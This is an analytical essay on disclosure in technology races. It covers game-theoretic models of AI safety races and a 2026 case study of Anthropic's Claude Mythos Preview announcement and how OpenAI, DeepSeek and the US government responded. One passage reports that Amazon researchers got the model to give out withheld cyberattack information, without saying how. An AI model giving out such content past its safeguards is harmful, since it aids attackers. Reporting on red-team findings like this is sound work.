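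If the charge is true, the leak probably did the United States little harm. William Burns, the CIA director, had confronted the Russians with the same findings in Moscow at the beginning of November, so they had already heard what China told them. Russia did learn that Washington was trying to recruit China against it, but American officials evidently considered that acceptable, since they continued to brief the Chinese after learning of the leak.

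The Chinese government may not have needed the warning either. *China asked Russia to delay Ukraine invasion until after Olympics* (2022), a Reuters story carried by the Cyprus Mail, describes a Western intelligence report that Chinese officials had asked Russia not to invade before the end of the Beijing Winter Olympics in February. Intelligence services disagreed about how to interpret the report. If Chinese officials did make that request, Qin and Wang were hiding what their government knew, and better American evidence would have made no difference.

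China had more to gain from telling Russia than from keeping the secret. It could show loyalty to its most powerful partner, and it risked losing only the chance of more American briefings, which it did not much want. Nicholas Burns, then the American ambassador in Beijing and no relation of the CIA director, says in Brookings' *The United States, China, and the War in Ukraine* (2025) that China has been "in Russia's corner" since the war began and has supplied the electronics that Russia's arms factories needed. The FSB had no similar reason to reveal the CIA's tip in 2017, because telling the Islamic State would only have endangered people in St Petersburg.

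How a rival uses shared information depends a great deal on whom it is about. A recipient gains most from a warning about a shared enemy, or a lock that prevents an accident neither side wants, by using it as the giver intended. China had more to gain from giving American intelligence about Russia to Russia than from using it as Washington intended. Washington was in effect asking China to side with it against a partner, and sharing the intelligence did not change China's reasons for refusing.

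A recipient can also exploit a warning about a shared enemy by working out where the information came from. Steven Hall, an American intelligence official who specialised in the region, retired in 2015 and later wrote that Russians can see American offers to cooperate against terrorism as naive, and look for ways to use them to undermine American intelligence gathering. It was unusual for the Americans to name the Crocus City Hall, because such a precise warning might have helped Russia discover how they knew.

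### Proof that nobody can show

The need to protect sources limits how convincing a warning can be, even between allies. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Biden ordered his officials to share as much as they could with allies and to declassify some of it. Before each item was released, officials from different agencies checked it for anything that could reveal a source. One European foreign minister told The Guardian, in an investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2026), that the Americans had really tried to warn them but had also said, "You have to take our word for it". Several governments remembered the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003 and refused to take the Americans' word.

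Anyone could check part of the American warning, because commercial satellite pictures showed tens of thousands of Russian troops moving towards Ukraine. France and Germany accepted this but disputed what Putin intended to do with the troops. Much of the American evidence on his intentions apparently came from intercepted communications, which Washington could not show without risking the loss of the source.

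Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, denies that secrecy was the problem. He says the evidence was overwhelming, but the allies had decided that an invasion made no sense. Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador to Ukraine, partly agrees, saying that both sides had the same information about the troops but differed over what Putin was thinking. Polish intelligence, which had good sources in Belarus, saw that the Russian soldiers there were mostly raw recruits short of fuel and ammunition, and reasonably concluded that nobody would send them to take Kyiv. Volodymyr Zelensky thought that talk of war might wreck Ukraine's economy even if Russia never attacked, and in November he sent an official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake. More proof might have persuaded a few of these governments, but Qin Gang was unlikely to believe Washington when France and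 Ukraine did not.

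## Formal models of disclosure in a technology race

In most historical cases, too much else was happening to tell what a disclosure did by itself. Stalin's spies had told him about the bomb before Truman did, and Gorbachev opened secret sites while his economy was failing. A mathematical model can isolate the effect of disclosure by holding everything else fixed, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions. Most models relevant to disclosure concern the risk of accidents, since developers of a powerful technology may neglect safety to finish first. Researchers use them to study whether this becomes more or less likely when rivals know more about each other.

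### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

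A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 after a disaster, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose Norland leads Sudria by Δ, both know it, and Norland has chosen safety level *s*. Sudria can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets Norland win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. Sudria therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. Norland prevents this by choosing a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 10% if the lead is 0.9 and 90% if the lead is 0.1.

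Teams that know only their own capability behave differently. A strong team can afford precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one gambles. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Teams that don't know even their own capability all choose the same level, μ/(2*e*), with the same maximum. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

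| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the first column, the teams are bitter enemies and openness makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and because the stronger team wins, this happens only when both are weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, the winner takes big risks whenever the two are close, which is more common than both being weak. In the second column, where enmity is lower and cutting corners can easily outweigh a difference in capability, openness is safer than private knowledge.

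The model holds enmity fixed, but supporters of disclosure hope mainly that it will make rivals less hostile. The same formulas show how far enmity would have to fall to keep disclosure from raising the risk. If the bitter enemies in the first column revealed their capabilities and this reduced enmity from 1 to about 0.76, the risk would stay at 33%. If enmity fell to 0.5, the risk would drop to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can hinder trust, but they don't estimate how much trust openness would create.

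### When a small lead is not enough

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, for example, although Soviet scientists had already discovered that it would work and had failed to apply it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give the weaker side a chance. If Norland's score is higher than Sudria's by *d*, Norland wins with this probability:

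1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small performance lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Decisiveness, *m*, determines how dangerous it is for two evenly matched rivals to know that they are even. Suppose both have chosen safety *s*, and Norland considers cutting its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning is worth *es* more than losing, so it gains *es* × *m*ε/4. It loses ε/2, because it has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, the risk of disaster is ε higher. The gain and loss balance when *s* equals 2/(*em*). With an enmity, *e*, of 0.9, both sides choose complete safety if *m* is 2. If *m* is 6, they choose about 0.37, which means a 63% chance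 of disaster, and if *m* is 10, they choose 0.22.

Openness makes rivals take fewer risks if they discover that they are far apart, because the leader feels safe and the laggard sees little point in gambling, but it makes them cut corners on safety if they discover that they are close. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues work through most fully, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

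Openness becomes safer when a race is less decisive, meaning that luck plays a larger part in who wins. Evenly matched rivals then gain little by cutting corners, and if they know they are even, they quickly restore their precautions. Rivals who know only their own capability adjust more slowly. The weak ones still cut corners because they expect their opponent to be stronger, and luck lets more of them win than in a more decisive race.

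If this is right, openness is best early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and becomes riskier as that becomes clearer. Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it from how certain the people involved sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. For AI the signs conflict. Developers can predict much of what more computing power will achieve, which suggests high decisiveness, but leads of a few months have not yet decided the race.

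The paper's historical examples are less persuasive than its algebra. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the missile gap as a race in which secrecy made the Americans think they were far behind, and the space race after Sputnik as one in which openness made two close rivals speed up. But the same Soviet rocket set off both reactions within the same few months. Their example of secrecy preventing a race is South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking a rival to follow, but none of its neighbours had a nuclear programme to accelerate.

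In a version of the model where the loser can also cause a disaster, the overall risk is higher, whatever the rivals know about each other. This version fits AI better, since several companies release powerful AI systems. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it has less reason to take them. Weaker competitors also have a reason to take more precautions, because these now matter even if they lose, but this effect is smaller.

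Both models compare a world where everyone knows everyone's capability with worlds where nobody does. Unilateral disclosure would fall in between, because Sudria would know both capabilities and Norland would know only its own. Neither paper solves that case. In their plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

### When a safety warning hurries a rival

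In the models so far, no one chooses whether to disclose anything. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) gives a laboratory that choice. Ding, of Renmin University in Beijing, is not the Jeffrey Ding who studied the sharing of nuclear locks. The paper was prompted by Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find serious flaws in widely used software.

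A laboratory has found proof that its AI can do something dangerous. If it publishes the proof, defenders can protect themselves, for instance by fixing the software. The proof does not show how advanced the laboratory's research is. But advanced laboratories make such discoveries more often, so a rival that reads the warning learns something about that as well. The rival then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, a response known as pursuit. The outcome depends on these quantities:

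- *q* is the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced. Here it is 0.6.
- *u* is how likely the rival must think it that the sender is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile. Here it is 0.4.
- *b* is what the sender gains by warning.
- *K_H* and *K_L* are what the sender loses if the rival speeds up. An advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead, and any other loses 1.
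- Preparing the warning also costs something. In this example, the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

The danger gives the rival a reason not to hurry, since an accident would hurt it too. The value of *u* already reflects this incentive.

Let *x* be the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. An advanced laboratory publishes a warning if its cost of publishing is no more than *b* − 3*x*, and any other laboratory does so if its cost is no more than *b* − *x*. Suppose *b* is 2. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones. This is above the 40% at which the rival would want to speed up. But if the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would gain 2 and lose 3 by warning, so it would not publish. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that was not worth chasing, and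 the rival would have no reason to speed up.

The only stable outcome lies between these extremes. The rival speeds up just often enough to leave exactly 40% of warnings coming from advanced laboratories, at which point it does not mind either way. Ding shows that the chance of pursuit is *b* divided by this threshold:

*K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*)

With the figures above, the threshold is 3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 / 0.2, or 4.6. The rival has a 43% chance of speeding up if the benefit is 2 and a 65% chance if it is 3, and it always speeds up if the benefit is above 4.6.

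| | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish their finding | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| Other laboratories that publish their finding | 16% | 23% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 43% | 65% | 100% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% | 43% |

The rival's belief that a sender is advanced stays at 40% because any change in it corrects itself. Suppose a government starts rewarding laboratories for warnings, which raises the benefit from 2 to 3. More of the advanced laboratories are now willing to publish, and if nothing else changed, the rival would think a sender more likely to be advanced than before. So the rival speeds up more often, which deters advanced laboratories from publishing until they again make up 40% of senders.

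An official reviewing the policy would see 50% more warnings, all accurate, from laboratories that were on average no more advanced than before. The official could easily miss that the rival was now speeding up more than twice as often overall.

Real companies don't decide at random whether to speed up, so the 43% is better understood as the sender's uncertainty about how the rival will react. The belief stays perfectly constant partly because the model has one rival with one known threshold. Ding shows that if a rival's costs are uncertain, its belief rises a little as the reward grows, but by less than it would if pursuit stayed the same.

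### When a warning still makes an accident less likely

A warning can still be worth giving even if it may lead a rival to speed up. In Ding's numerical example, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival speeding up raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces risk as long as the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time. With the threshold of 4.6, each warning lowers the risk by about 1.3 points at a benefit of 2 and by 0.4 points at a benefit of 3, but raises it by 1 point at a benefit of 5. Increasing the benefit from 2 to 3 produces more warnings but a smaller total reduction in risk.

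Ding also proves a more general result. Suppose a laboratory's only gain from warning a rival is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the laboratory too. It has to spend money to prepare the warning and may lose some of its lead, so it will warn the rival only if doing so prevents more risk than it adds by making the rival hurry. Its decision to warn is therefore evidence that the warning made an accident less likely.

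This guarantee no longer holds when disclosure brings outside rewards, because a company that wins customers, investors or legal protection by publishing might do so even if the harm from the rival's haste outweighed the benefit to defenders. Announcing a dangerous capability usually also advertises an impressive product, so the guarantee probably covers few real warnings. The guarantee also fails if the warning protects the company's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

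A confidential channel can help. Ding lets laboratories send their proof to defenders without the rival seeing it, while keeping the option of a public warning. In the paper's example, the chance of pursuit after a public warning drops from 61% to 8%, and the overall reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. This would be much harder between countries. To protect Sudria's banks, Norland has to tell people in Sudria, whose government may be supervising both the banks' defences and the rival AI programme.

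All of this assumes that the rival can still catch up. If an advanced laboratory's lead were too large to close, learning of it would give the rival less reason to spend money on speeding up, because the race would already be lost. Advanced laboratories would then have an extra reason to publish, and their warnings would discourage rivals from trying to catch up.

Companies may well give up in this way, but hostile governments are less predictable. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that an only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The Soviet Union stayed in the missile competition after Gilpatric described the American lead in 1961.

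### How a rival interprets silence

If a government could prove something reassuring but doesn't, its rival may wonder why. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose ten companies each have a different safety score from 1 to 10 and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders at first assume that a silent company has the average score, 5.5, so companies with scores of 6 or more publish. The average among the silent companies is now 3, so those with scores of 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the company with a score of 1 is silent, and outsiders correctly infer that it has the lowest score.

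By this reasoning, if Norland could easily prove that its AI cannot attack Sudria's power grid and chose not to, Sudria should assume that the AI can. That strengthens the case for disclosure, since staying silent would not preserve the status quo. But the argument requires outsiders to know that the proof exists and that producing it has no drawbacks. Letting weapons inspectors in had drawbacks for Saddam Hussein, so his obstruction was only weak evidence that he had weapons.

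In Ding's model neither condition holds, and silence does not alarm the rival. Most laboratories that say nothing have found nothing dangerous. Even among laboratories that have found something dangerous, about 90% stay silent when the benefit is 2, because a warning would cost too much to prepare or might prompt pursuit by the rival. The rival cannot tell these cases apart, so it keeps to its planned pace.

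Regular reporting makes silence more informative. If Norland publishes the results of a particular test every January and then skips a year, Sudria knows that the results probably exist and that Norland is able to publish them. A single disclosure creates a much weaker expectation of further disclosure, though China's wish to keep its missile notices voluntary suggests that governments worry about creating any such expectation.

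Ding finds that when the reward for warning is very small (0.5, for example), laboratories can get stuck keeping quiet because each expects a rival to treat any warning as a sign of a big lead. Ding thinks this situation is fragile. A laboratory with little progress has less to lose from pursuit and is therefore the most likely to warn first, so the first warning should not alarm a sensible rival.

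Ding also assumes that everyone can check the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers a laboratory that suspects its competitor of exaggerating a danger to slow it down. Laboratories may then demand so much evidence that even a compelling warning does not lead to joint action. A sender that reveals only its most alarming results makes the problem worse. Warnings are most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the danger itself, but such a rival is probably also close in capability, and close rivals cut the most corners in a decisive race.

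### Trading openness for restraint

In some models, openness does better as part of a bargain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that could both make money for longer if they let AI advance only as fast as safety research. Each firm can see the AI models its rival has released, but not what the rival has built since. If one firm secretly works at full speed, the other notices only after a delay, *L*. By then the cheat has gained a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can advance AI. If *g* is 0.5, a six-month delay gives a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress, and a one-month delay gives a lead of about two weeks.

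When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can keep to the slower pace only if they can detect cheating quickly enough, because otherwise each firm would gain by cheating. They can therefore both benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator. Openness matters less when the risk is low enough that firms race however quickly they can detect cheating, or high enough that they hold back even if detection is slow. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

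The benefit depends on both sides revealing their progress. If only Norland does, Sudria no longer has to fear that Norland is cheating. But Norland still cannot see what Sudria is doing, so it has as much reason to race as before.

Companies could go further and publish their methods. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's main scenario, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that set the best common pace for all three, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Gan shows that the laboratories would slow to that pace without a rule if each immediately published every finding that made AI more capable. None could then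 get ahead by working faster, so they would lose the prize for being first but still have the shared danger as a reason to slow down.

The 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan also notes that in practice laboratories would again have a reason to race if publication came late or if they kept some research private. Published methods would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. This is a serious omission for anyone thinking of applying the idea to China, because the Smyth Report helped the Soviet bomb programme choose its factories.

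*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, proposes an exchange similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because either side can go back to racing if the other breaks it. A steady supply of knowledge also keeps the laggard capable enough to make that threat credible, which a single transfer would not.

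When winning is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to offer anything in exchange for restraint. Both governments would have to agree roughly how large the gap was, which narrows the opportunity further. The leader also needs something to share that, unlike the research reactor Canada supplied to India, does not help with the forbidden technology.

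### Intentions, spies and governments

In these race models, a disclosure can change what rivals believe about each other's progress or about a danger, but not about each other's aims, because everyone knows from the start how hostile everyone else is. In Kydd's model of reassurance, players can reveal that they are friendly, but none of them is developing a technology that the other might copy or try to match. A real disclosure can reveal both intentions and progress. Norland's list of fifty flaws in the software of Sudria's banks would be good evidence of friendly intent, but it would also show Sudria how good Norland's AI had become at finding flaws.

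Emery-Xu and colleagues say future work should let states disclose information voluntarily and spy on each other, which their model does not allow. Ding's model has no spying either, so the rival learns about the sender's progress only from whether the sender publishes. If Sudria had a spy in the laboratory, a public warning would tell it little new and should be less likely to provoke it. But governments do not always use their spies' reports sensibly, as Beria's slowness over the hydrogen bomb showed.

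Ding, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh study laboratories or firms competing for money, but governments have different things to lose. A company that falls behind loses customers, while a government may fear for the country's survival and so may accept a much higher risk of an accident to avoid losing. A government can also respond in ways a company cannot, such as bombing its rival's data centres. The American government could order every laboratory in the country to publish its findings or slow down, but nobody can give that order to both the United States and China.

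## Claude Mythos Preview: a frontier capability made public in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert, and said it would not put the model on general sale. This is the best recent example of a leading developer revealing a dangerous capability while withholding it.

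Anthropic wanted companies to repair their software before attackers had models as good as this one; it was not trying to reassure China. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names China among the states that sponsor cyberattacks and argues that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official could hardly have taken it as a friendly gesture. The case can therefore show how rivals react to news of a dangerous capability, but not whether they return goodwill.

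### What Anthropic revealed and what it kept back

Anthropic revealed that the capability existed and much about how strong it was. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

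*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor. Anthropic's staff had asked the older model to turn known flaws in Firefox, all since repaired, into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. The paper also reports that a thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

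Anthropic withheld the model from the public. It also withheld details of almost all the flaws, because more than 99% of them had no fix yet and publishing would have helped attackers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

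Anthropic did not publish its training method, but Carlini and colleagues disclosed that they had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill had come from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently. Smyth thought the great disclosure of 1945 was that a bomb could be made at all. This was a small disclosure of the same kind, because a laboratory already improving its models at programming now knew that it did not need to train them specifically for hacking. It would probably have learned this within months anyway by testing its own models.

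### How much a rival could check

Anthropic committed itself to claims it could not yet prove by publishing cryptographic hashes for some of the flaws it was keeping secret. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and nobody can work back from the string to the document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the model found the flaw by itself.

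Outside evaluators reached broadly the same conclusion. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it improved on earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks, though such abilities had already been improving quickly. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting security flaws.

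Chinese officials could not run these tests, so they had to rely on Western testers. Their one independent check was that some of the repaired flaws were in open-source software, where a competent engineer in Beijing could confirm that they had been real.

The repairs also protected Chinese users of that software. American spies can no longer use the repaired flaws, so the repairs might look like a costly signal by the standard of Norland's list of fifty bank flaws. But Beijing could not know whether Anthropic had reported everything it found, and the model could always find more. Anthropic also did not offer to search the software that only China uses.

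### OpenAI's response

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, acted within a week. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated 14 April, it announced that it was opening its restricted cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refuses fewer requests from vetted security workers. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Glasswing. Haotian Ding's paper on safety warnings notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

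OpenAI had started this work much earlier, although the dates make it look like a response to Anthropic. It had been paying for defensive research since 2023, and it launched the restricted programme on 5 February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI could have brought an announcement forward in a week, but it is much less likely to have planned, trained and tested a special version of a model in that time.

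OpenAI then caught up quickly, at least by one measure. It began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026) and updated the model on 22 June. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Reproducing known flaws is easier than finding new ones, so the two models may not have been equally capable at other tasks.

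If OpenAI could match that score eleven weeks after the announcement, it was probably already close behind Anthropic when the announcement came. Ding thinks no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The most likely effect is that OpenAI publicized its work sooner and more heavily.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

The best evidence that the disclosure hurried a rival is a fundraising round by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory. Until the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had relied on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and had never taken outside money. In June it raised $7.4 billion, the largest first fundraising by any Chinese startup. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that Mythos had changed his mind about taking outside money (*Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting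 Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*).

These sources are anonymous, and DeepSeek had other reasons to want money. Training the best models was becoming far more expensive, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders. Pointing to a frightening American model could also help it persuade investors. Still, the sources describe a direct link between the announcement and a decision that reversed three years of practice, and no comparable evidence exists for OpenAI. DeepSeek would probably have needed outside money eventually, though perhaps later than June.

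Other Chinese reactions are harder to trace to one cause. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary, includes arguments that the model undermined Chinese laboratories' business models and that Glasswing put China at a disadvantage. By late June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), Chinese security firms and leading state universities were building teams of AI agents and human specialists for defence and attack. China had trained hackers long before Mythos, so some of this work would have happened regardless. The announcement is more likely to have influenced the emphasis on AI agents, though models from OpenAI and others also gave reason for it.

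Some Chinese developers say they cannot leave the race, whatever any single company announces. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match Liu's work within a year. Liu reasoned that slowing down would be pointless because other companies would carry on, so there was no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". Liu especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The spiral model describes this kind of fear, but better information about Mythos would not have helped because Liu's fear was about who would own the technology.

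### A request in Singapore

On 12 May The New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank had approached Anthropic in Singapore and asked for access to Mythos. Anthropic refused immediately. The request alarmed the US National Security Council, according to *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, The European Conservative's summary of the report.

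The disclosure prompted this request, but the motive is uncertain. Chinese think tanks often have links to the government, but one representative's question does not show that the government was behind it. The representative may have wanted to defend Chinese networks, as Glasswing's members were defending American ones, or to study a rival's best model. Anthropic could not have known which, and the same access would have served either purpose.

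Refusing was safer for Anthropic, but it left China aware of a threat without the tool that others were using to defend against it. As a compromise, Anthropic could have offered to search particular Chinese software for flaws and report them to its makers, without giving anyone in China access to the model. But a list of flaws in Chinese banking software is as useful to an attacker as to a bank until the bank fixes them, and Washington might have objected to any help at all.

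### The June order on foreign access

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Some of its restrictions were aimed at Chinese laboratories, according to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles for China's AI labs* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic withdrew part of its enforcement plan after researchers around the world complained.

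The American government went much further on Friday 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the underlying Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. The company could not separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut both models off for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

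Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes the reported causes. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information it was supposed to withhold about cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told senior officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the weakness was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

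Semafor, a news site, reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same weakness, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. The suspicion remains unconfirmed and does not prove that the disclosure gave Chinese actors the capability.

The order was a response to Fable 5's release, not to the April announcement, when the model was withheld from the public. But the announcement may have made the order more likely. Officials already considered Mythos uniquely dangerous, partly because Anthropic had told them so, and one said no other model on the market had reached its level. Ten days after the order, OpenAI updated its own model, which had a slightly higher score, and met no public restriction. Axios could not find out why. The administration was also in a dispute with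 Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order.

If companies conclude that Anthropic suffered for its candour, they will have a reason to keep quiet next time. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly warned about what laboratories would tell the government.

The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). There were more than 100 of them, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). In a mid-July interview for Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (2026), the State Department's Jacob Helberg defended the curbs on foreign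 access as a brief measure to protect infrastructure.

Even so, the order gave foreign governments and companies a reason to build their own models. Politicians in France and Britain complained about depending on technology that the US government could cut off. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a new model that anyone could download, and said that no one should be able to withdraw advanced AI at any moment. Its shares rose more than 30% in a day.

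Beijing also considered copying the restrictions. In July, officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting access to the companies' own models, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). So the American attempt to keep a capability from China may have made China more secretive. The April disclosure had no such effect in the two months before the order.

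### AlphaGo and a rumour about mathematics

People who expect announcements to provoke China often point to AlphaGo, a program Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In May 2017 a newer version beat China's Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's success the country's "Sputnik moment".

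The Chinese government had already made AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. It issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match, so work on that plan had probably begun earlier. The Obama administration's AI reports that October gave Chinese planners another reason to act. AlphaGo probably brought the 2017 plan more attention from senior leaders, and perhaps more money, but it is unlikely to be the reason China had a plan.

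DeepMind also gave away more than Anthropic did. It described AlphaGo's method in Nature two months before the Seoul match, and in March 2017 a program from the Chinese company Tencent won an international computer Go tournament. The match would have impressed spectators without the article, but Tencent would have found it harder to build its program.

In a more recent case, OpenAI has reported that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. The cause is much clearer here, because the company itself gave the reason and the gap was too short for much else to explain the effort. Ding cites this as documented evidence that laboratories respond to signs of a rival's progress.

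In mathematics, however, OpenAI could assign existing models and a few researchers to a new problem almost at once, whereas training a better model takes months and a great deal of money. The episode is also awkward for advocates of secrecy, because OpenAI was responding to a rumour, and the rival lost its head start without any official disclosure. Bohr had warned Roosevelt about this effect of leaks in 1944.

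### Did Mythos bring Washington and Beijing to the table?

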